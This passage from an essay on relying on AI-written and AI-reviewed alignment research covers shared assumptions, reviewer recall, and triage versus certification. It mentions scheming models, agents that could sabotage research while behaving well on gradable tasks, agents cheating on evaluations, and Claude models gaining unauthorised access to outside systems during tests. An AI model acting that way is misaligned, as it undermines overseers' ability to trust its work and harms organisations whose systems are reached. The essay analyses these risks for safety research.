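A developer who treats the papers as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 90. Another hundred passes would still leave the risk at about 9%, because passes add no information if the assumption is false. A single study that cut the chance of a false assumption from 10% to 1% would reduce the risk to about 1%.

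This can happen even if none of the ten papers contains a mistake, because the mistake comes when someone combines them. Each paper could state the assumption and its uncertainty correctly, and a perfect reviewer would pass them all.

Some shared assumptions are easy to notice, such as two papers' use of the same technique. Others are hidden, and a group of papers can be linked even if no two of them are. New links can also appear suddenly. If a model learned to influence its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't would fail at once. Investors in bundled mortgages underestimated similar links before the 2008 financial crisis. They relied on correlations from years of rising house prices, and many more loans than they expected failed together when prices fell.

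A developer could base its assessment on a few key papers to leave fewer links to consider. But if an agent picked the papers, the developer would have to trust the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues also mention Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that safety engineers use to record how pieces of evidence depend on each other. These could work well for known links, but they can't include an assumption nobody has noticed.

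### Would people discount the research?

Some critics of this argument expect people to be more sceptical. They think readers who know that AI-written papers contain errors, but can't tell where, will give all of them less weight. Millions of such papers might then change people's minds no more than thousands of human ones would. On this view, wasted research is the main problem and false confidence is a smaller one.

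This is a fair correction, since a developer can discount its agents' papers, but a simple discount doesn't solve the problem of shared assumptions. If the developer counted the ten papers as five, it would estimate a 3% chance of scheming, when the correct figure is 9%. If it counted 100 papers as 50, its estimate would be practically zero, and the correct figure would still be about 9%. The developer would have to limit how much confidence any number of papers could give it, and to set that limit well, it would need to know how likely the shared assumption was to be false.

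Another criticism is that the argument focuses too much on combining evidence. If a whole field asks the wrong question, no method of combining the answers will help. For example, aircraft have crashed while their autopilots worked as specified, because the pilots misunderstood what the automation was doing. Explaining the problem took researchers who studied people as well as engineers. AI reviewers that judge papers by a field's current standards could easily miss that the field is asking the wrong question.

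Defenders of AI review can also point out that human review is fallible. Carlsmith notes that human experts disagree about which existing alignment research is good. The fairest test would compare AI-checked research with human-checked research that took the same time and money, but no one seems to have run it. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research contains hidden errors and argue only that automated research may contain more. If it doesn't, AI reviewers might be as good as human ones, but both might still be too unreliable for a decision a developer can't reverse.

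### Can trust rest on how the research was made?

Little direct evidence supports the premise that reviewers' misses are independent enough of authors' errors. Models give the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance, so a reviewer may do much worse on errors that a similar author missed than on errors in general. Authors who resubmit until a draft is accepted also select for drafts that the reviewer wrongly accepts.

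Carlsmith offers a way to rely less on reviewers. People can evaluate work by examining the work itself or the process that produced it, and they usually do both. Someone reading a physics textbook can check the equations, but can also consider who wrote and reviewed the book. A manager whose code review catches only accidental bugs can still trust the code if the manager has good reason to think the programmer isn't hiding any.

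For an AI agent, evidence about the process could come from tasks people can grade. Suppose people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not level 3. They could train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, that is some evidence that a model trained on levels 1 and 2 would also do well on level 3. Similarly, an agent that reports its failures honestly on tasks with known answers is more likely to do so on other tasks.

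Bowkis and colleagues would answer that nobody can confirm the last step without being able to grade level 3. They make a similar objection to splitting a hard question into easier ones, or having two AI systems debate it in front of a human judge, because someone must still decide, for instance, how relevant an experiment on one model is to another. Carlsmith also doubts that these methods can make up for a very large gap in expertise. Even with such help, a crowd of untrained online workers would probably struggle to evaluate new string theory research. But the gap between human experts and an agent working at their level is much smaller.

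Evidence about the process may also be getting harder to collect. AISI reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In Anthropic's August experiment, one reason to believe the monitor had caught most of the cheating was that agents revealed their plans in their reasoning. An agent that deliberately sabotaged research would make every check less reliable, because it could hide its errors where reviewers are weakest and behave well on the tasks that people can grade.

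### Testing reviewers on finished research

Researchers could test several of these premises directly. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research projects that finished after a model's training cutoff. An agent would receive a project's early notes, code and results, and researchers would compare its judgements with what the original team eventually found. Another option is to give non-experts AI help with questions that only experts can answer. If the help led the non-experts to the experts' answers, it might also help experts with questions that are too hard for them. To test whether agents can combine related evidence, researchers could have them forecast sets of events that depend on one another.

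The same approach could work for natural errors. AISI built an AI monitor to look for cheating in its capability evaluations, then tested it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand to estimate how much it misses. AISI still treats the monitor's counts as minimums. The examples leave out cheating that people overlooked, so the monitor may miss more than estimated.

Testing reviewers on finished research introduces a similar bias, because questions with a known answer are probably more clearly defined than open ones. A reviewer's skill at judging the first kind may not carry over to the second. A modest change of field in the third round of the Predicting Replicability Challenge was enough to make forecasts less reliable. Still, a good score on finished alignment research would be much better evidence than a good score on psychology papers.

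### Will people correct errors in time?

When AI developers make a mistake in capabilities research, a training run may fail and they can try again. Carlsmith points out that they may not get a second attempt after a critical mistake in a safety assessment. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay adds that revenue eventually shows whether capabilities research has worked, while people have only their own fallible judgement to evaluate alignment.

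Recent incidents show that correction can be slow even when a developer is looking for errors. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four evaluations in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models online. Anthropic found three of the incidents after a scan of about 141,000 transcripts, but the AI search used in the scan had missed a set of relevant ones. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while preparing transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, and then found the fourth incident, which dated from January.

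Anthropic then corrected the error by searching about 481 million transcripts. It found no other incident as serious, and it told the organisations affected. But the January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and the search might have stayed incomplete for longer if Anthropic had not been preparing to share its records.

Real overall safety assessments also contain warnings about the process that produced them. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged the overall risk to be very low, though higher than for its earlier models. It disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, which it did not think made the model a significant risk. But it wrote that the same rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

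Outside reviewers can help only as much as their access allows. Three METR researchers assessed part of a later Anthropic report in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on the company's own internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expect the terms of future reviews to be different. Reviewers who see only a report can find weak reasoning in it, but they have little chance of discovering an evaluation the company left out.

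The best argument for relying on correction is that AI may improve in small steps, which would let developers learn from each system's failures before failures became catastrophic. Griffin treats this as one of the main points of disagreement, along with how much today's experiments reveal about systems far more capable than people. Errors in safety research have so far caused limited harm, which gives the argument some support, but that support will weaken as AI systems become capable of harm that people can't undo.

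### Triage and certification

Whether an AI reviewer is good enough depends on what people do with its verdicts. They can use its flags to decide what to check first (triage), or rely on a claim because the reviewer passed it (certification).

The hypothetical reviewer from the 1,000-claim example, which has 71% recall, is already useful for triage. People who check the 222 claims it flags will find 142 unsound ones, compared with about 44 if they checked 222 claims at random. The reviewer misses 58 unsound claims, but people would probably have missed more without it. Its main drawback is the time they spend on the 80 false alarms.

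Certification requires far better recall. Suppose a safety assessment holds only if all 20 of its claims are sound, and the developer wants a 95% chance that they are. If the errors are independent, no more than about 0.26% of the claims that pass can be unsound (1 − 0.95^(1/20)). With 200 unsound claims in every 1,000 and the same 10% false-positive rate, the reviewer would need a recall of about 99.1%, missing only about two of the 200 unsound claims instead of 58.

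False alarms matter less here than in triage, because a developer that rejects some sound research loses time and useful results but isn't led to release a dangerous system.

Showing that a reviewer has 99.1% recall would also take a large test. To be 95% confident, researchers would need it to catch about 320 known errors in a row. A perfect score on a test with 100 errors, the size of Litvak's, would only show that it probably misses fewer than 3% of errors. The test errors would also have to resemble the errors in alignment research.

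A developer could rely less on the reviewer by designing an assessment that still holds if a few claims are wrong. For example, it could use several different lines of evidence, each of which might be enough to reveal a scheming model. This works well if the lines of evidence fail independently. If they all depend on the same assumption, the assessment is no safer than that assumption, even if the reviewer has high recall.

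It is now realistic to certify narrow claims that a proof checker or a clean rerun can settle, but someone still has to judge what those claims imply about a new AI system.

If people check only the papers that an AI reviewer flags, they may gradually start to treat the rest as sound, even if no one decided that passing the AI review should certify a paper. A developer can guard against this by having experts thoroughly check a random sample of the papers that passed. If the experts checked 300 and found them all sound, the developer could be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the passed papers contained errors those experts can detect.
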